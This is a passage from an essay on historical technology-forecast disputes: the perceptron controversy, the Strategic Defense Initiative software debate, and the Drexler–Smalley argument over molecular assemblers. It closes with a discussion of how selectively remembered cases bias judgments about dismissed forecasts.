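An extra layer of units lets a perceptron detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit in that layer switches on if at least one input is on, another switches on only if both are, and the output subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they didn't know how to train them, because it wasn't obvious which inner weights to change when the output was wrong. Minsky and Papert judged that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", but they had no proof.

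Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, describes how the dispute ended for three American groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved to filters that adapt to noise in signals. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Both groups had begun to leave neural networks before Minsky and Papert's book came out. In the third group, Rosenblatt carried on with little money until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

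Many people came to believe that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. In a 1996 paper, Olazaran argues that this official interpretation resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority and needed to justify its approach. Researchers close to the work could read the same results in several ways. If he is right, something other than the technical results ended the dispute. But someone who left the field in 1965 because neural networks were hard to train had a good technical reason.

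The dispute reopened in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with inner layers. This method measures the error at the output and works backward, using calculus, to find how much each weight contributed to it. Others had found versions of the method earlier, but few people had noticed.

Papert did not concede. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history cast him in a story with "fairytale resonances" about two daughters of an older science, one natural and one artificial. He admitted that some hostility had gone into *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Minsky, but he thought people were exaggerating the power of the new networks. He and Minsky reissued the book in 1988 with a new closing chapter, in which they questioned whether success on small problems would carry over to large ones.

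That doubt was reasonable for a long time. Neural networks fell out of favor again in the 1990s. In 2012 a network trained by Hinton and two of his students misidentified about 15% of the pictures in an image-recognition contest, compared with 26% for the best rival. Most researchers in that field switched to neural networks within a few years. Forty-three years after Minsky and Papert called many-layered networks sterile, evidence had shown that they were worth pursuing, but it had not settled whether the Navy's forecast of a conscious machine was right.

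### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Computers would have to track thousands of objects and aim the weapons.

David Parnas, a leading expert on software design, resigned in 1985 from the panel advising the program on computing. He wrote in his resignation letter that he could not in good conscience accept further payment "for useless effort". *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the essays he submitted with the letter. He insisted that his conclusions did not rest on political judgments, which was credible because he had long advised the US Navy and had no general objection to military research.

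His main argument, The New York Times (1985) reported, was that large programs become reliable only when people correct them after realistic use, which would never be possible for a missile defense. He told a conference that realistic testing "would require a series of nuclear wars". An attack might also be over in 30 minutes, leaving no time for repairs.

To be 95% confident that the system would fail in fewer than one battle in ten, officials would need to see it succeed in 29 realistic battles in a row. A system that fails one time in ten has just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of doing that by luck.

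Supporters replied that engineers had already handled programs of comparable length and complexity. They expected that first-class people would succeed with a determined effort, perhaps helped by new ways to test programs. They also accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. Some pointed to the Apollo missions, but Parnas thought this comparison was mistaken because engineers could make predictions about a flight to the Moon that nobody could make about an enemy's attack.

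The panel that Parnas had left gave a better answer. It agreed that software for a tightly centralized system might be unmanageable, but recommended a loose network of battle stations that could each fight alone. Engineers could then write simpler programs and test each station separately. Parnas was not persuaded, because the stations would still affect one another in battle in ways that tests of a single station would not reveal. The stations might also all contain the same error and fail together.

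The two sides also wanted different things from the system. A defense that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would still let 1,000 through. That was enough for some supporters, because it might make Soviet planners less confident in a first strike. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, judged the system by Reagan's larger aim of ending the fear of nuclear weapons. A shield that nobody could trust would not achieve that aim, because it would not let the United States abandon deterrence.

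Nobody found out whether the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative would have worked. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States turned to defending against much smaller attacks, and the Clinton administration ended the program in 1993. Most people then abandoned the question. Parnas kept his view, and his opponents never had to give up theirs. The question could easily return, and in 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a new national missile shield.

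### Molecular assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler predicted molecular assemblers, devices that could position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions (Rudy Baum, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, 2003). He expected them to make almost any product cheaply, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might spread out of control.

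The copying mattered because a single assembler would be too slow to be useful. At a billion atoms a second, it would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. But if it copied itself, and every assembler kept doing the same, 60 rounds of doubling would produce more than a billion billion assemblers.

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers, machines meant to build things atom by atom, were impossible. He wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a chemical reaction. Those fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not let go.

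In an open letter of April 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, already do precise chemistry without them. Smalley replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped found, announced that Smalley now agreed assemblers could use tools like enzymes, but it left out his argument that enzymes need water and can make only the sorts of things found in living bodies, which do not include steel or computer chips. Drexler said he had in mind machines that press molecules together without water or enzymes, and Smalley said such machines would never work.

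Drexler and Smalley also accused each other of damaging public support for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Smalley complained that talk of self-copying robots was frightening children. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas rigorously in 1992. Even if that was fair, his designs may still be impossible to build.

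Government policy favored Smalley's position. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), which was sympathetic to Drexler, reported that American nanotechnology policy excluded molecular assembly. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorized $3.7 billion for nanotechnology. Researchers spent the money mainly on materials, electronics and medicine. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well Drexler's systems might perform. It recommended experiments to find out, but few were done.

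Smalley died in 2005 without changing his mind about mechanical assemblers. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. By late 2026 nobody had built a general-purpose assembler. This counts against Kurzweil's date, but it is weaker evidence about whether assemblers are possible, because hardly anyone had been paid to try to build one. The dispute ended partly for reasons other than evidence or argument, and partly because people stopped pursuing it.

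### The four cases together

| | Atomic energy | Neural networks | Strategic Defense Initiative | Molecular assemblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A chain reaction will release energy on an industrial scale | Perceptrons will lead to machines that see, talk and think | A shield will make nuclear missiles obsolete | Tiny machines will build almost anything from molecules |
| Main doubters | Rutherford, Fermi | Minsky and Papert | Parnas | Smalley |
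| Their reason | Bombarding atoms takes more energy than it releases (Rutherford) | Simple perceptrons can't do some basic tasks, and larger ones looked unpromising | Nobody can test the software realistically | Fingers made of atoms are too fat and too sticky |
| What ended or suspended it | Resolution by a working reactor | Closure by other means, then a revival and resolution by results | Closure by other means after the Cold War, then abandonment | Closure by funding policy, then abandonment |
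| Time | 9 years (1933–1942) | 11 years to the 1969 book, 17 more to the revival, 26 more to general acceptance | 10 years (1983–1993), unresolved | 17 years to the 2003 exchange, unresolved after 40 |
| Did the doubters change their minds? | Fermi did, but Rutherford died first | Not when the revival came | No | No, though Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry |

In all four cases the doubters had a strong objection to one method, and the proponents proposed a different one. Szilard used neutrons instead of protons, Rosenblatt's successors trained networks with more layers, the SDI panel proposed separate battle stations, and Drexler said his assemblers needed no fingers. The alternatives worked for atomic energy and neural networks, and nobody has fully tested the other two. Showing that one method fails therefore does not rule out a technology, unless every other method would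 meet the same obstacle.

But proponents can't assume that another method exists. Szilard searched for five years and was about to give up his patent when other people discovered what he needed. If uranium had released fewer neutrons, the reactor would not have worked, however clever his idea was.

### Why some disputes ended in a demonstration

Before building a reactor, Fermi and his colleagues could count neutrons from a small sample and calculate whether a large stack was likely to work. Both doubters and believers accepted the calculation. Neural network researchers had no theory that good, but their experiments were cheap, and faster computers let them try larger networks every few years. They could also test whether a finished network could sort pictures it had never seen.

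A full demonstration of SDI would have required a nuclear attack. Engineers could test parts of the system, but the two sides disagreed about whether those tests were evidence of how the whole would perform. Critics and defenders of missile accuracy had disagreed in a similar way. Drexler and Smalley never agreed on a modest first experiment that would count for or against assemblers. Without one, agencies had little reason to pay for research that Smalley, a Nobel laureate, called impossible.

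Which technologies got a demonstration also depended partly on money and fear. The American government paid for the Chicago reactor during the war because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Without that fear, physicists might have argued about chain reactions for another decade. SDI lost its main purpose when the Soviet Union broke up. The way a dispute ended can therefore be better evidence of what governments wanted at the time than of whether the doubters were right.

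A successful demonstration can confirm only part of a forecast. The half-watt reactor proved that a chain reaction was possible, but not that it would provide cheap electricity. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected the next generation to have electrical energy "too cheap to meter". That generation did not get it, although by then nobody doubted the physics. People had also begun to argue about whether nuclear power was safe, and showing that a reactor worked could not settle that dispute.

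### Why remembered cases mislead

The story of Szilard is popular with people who warn about superintelligence. A famous expert dismisses a dangerous technology, a lesser-known man foresees it, and the expert turns out to be wrong within ten years. The story is retold on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

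Skeptics can cite other disputes, in which the experts who dismissed a claim were right. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) lists three claims that caused fierce controversies and that scientists eventually rejected or disregarded: N-rays, a form of radiation that a French physicist thought he had discovered in 1903; water memory, the idea that water retains an effect from substances no longer in it; and cold fusion, which two chemists claimed in 1989 to have achieved in a jar at room temperature.

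Neither list shows how often dismissed ideas succeed, because people remember some outcomes far better than others. Suppose experts dismiss 100 bold forecasts, of which 10 come true and 90 fail. If people later remember 8 of the successes but only 9 of the failures, then 8 of the 17 cases they remember, or 47%, will be successes, even though the true rate is 10%. Someone who collects embarrassing failures can just as easily make the opposite error. The four disputes compared here are not a random sample either, so the fact that two ended in success doesn't mean that such forecasts have a 50% chance of coming true.

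Counting every recorded controversy would reduce the bias but not remove it. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* also compared scientific papers that had attracted published criticism with papers that hadn't, and found that criticism was an early sign of high impact, measured by citations. One explanation is that scientists seldom criticize papers they consider unimportant. If so, the known controversies leave out many ideas that experts ignored, most of which probably led to nothing.

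Disputes that faded are also easy to forget because they have no dramatic ending. No one proved Smalley right or wrong, for example. Some abandoned ideas might have worked if anyone had funded them, as neural networks did after most researchers had given up on them. Abandoned ideas look like failures in the record, which can make the doubters seem more accurate than they were.

Stories also change as people retell them. Rutherford limited his remark to the means and knowledge of 1933. Szilard recalled him saying, without that qualification, that anyone who talked about releasing atomic energy on a large scale was talking moonshine. The original statement was true, since in 1933 even Szilard had no element that would work. The shortened version is a better warning against trusting experts because it is a prediction that failed.

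The history of neural networks can support either side. Skeptics can point out that the Navy was said to expect a conscious machine in 1958, and that nobody had built one decades later. But leading experts also called the approach sterile before it became the basis of modern AI, which proponents can cite. A fairer comparison would start from a list of forecasts recorded before their outcomes were known and count all of them, including the forgotten ones.
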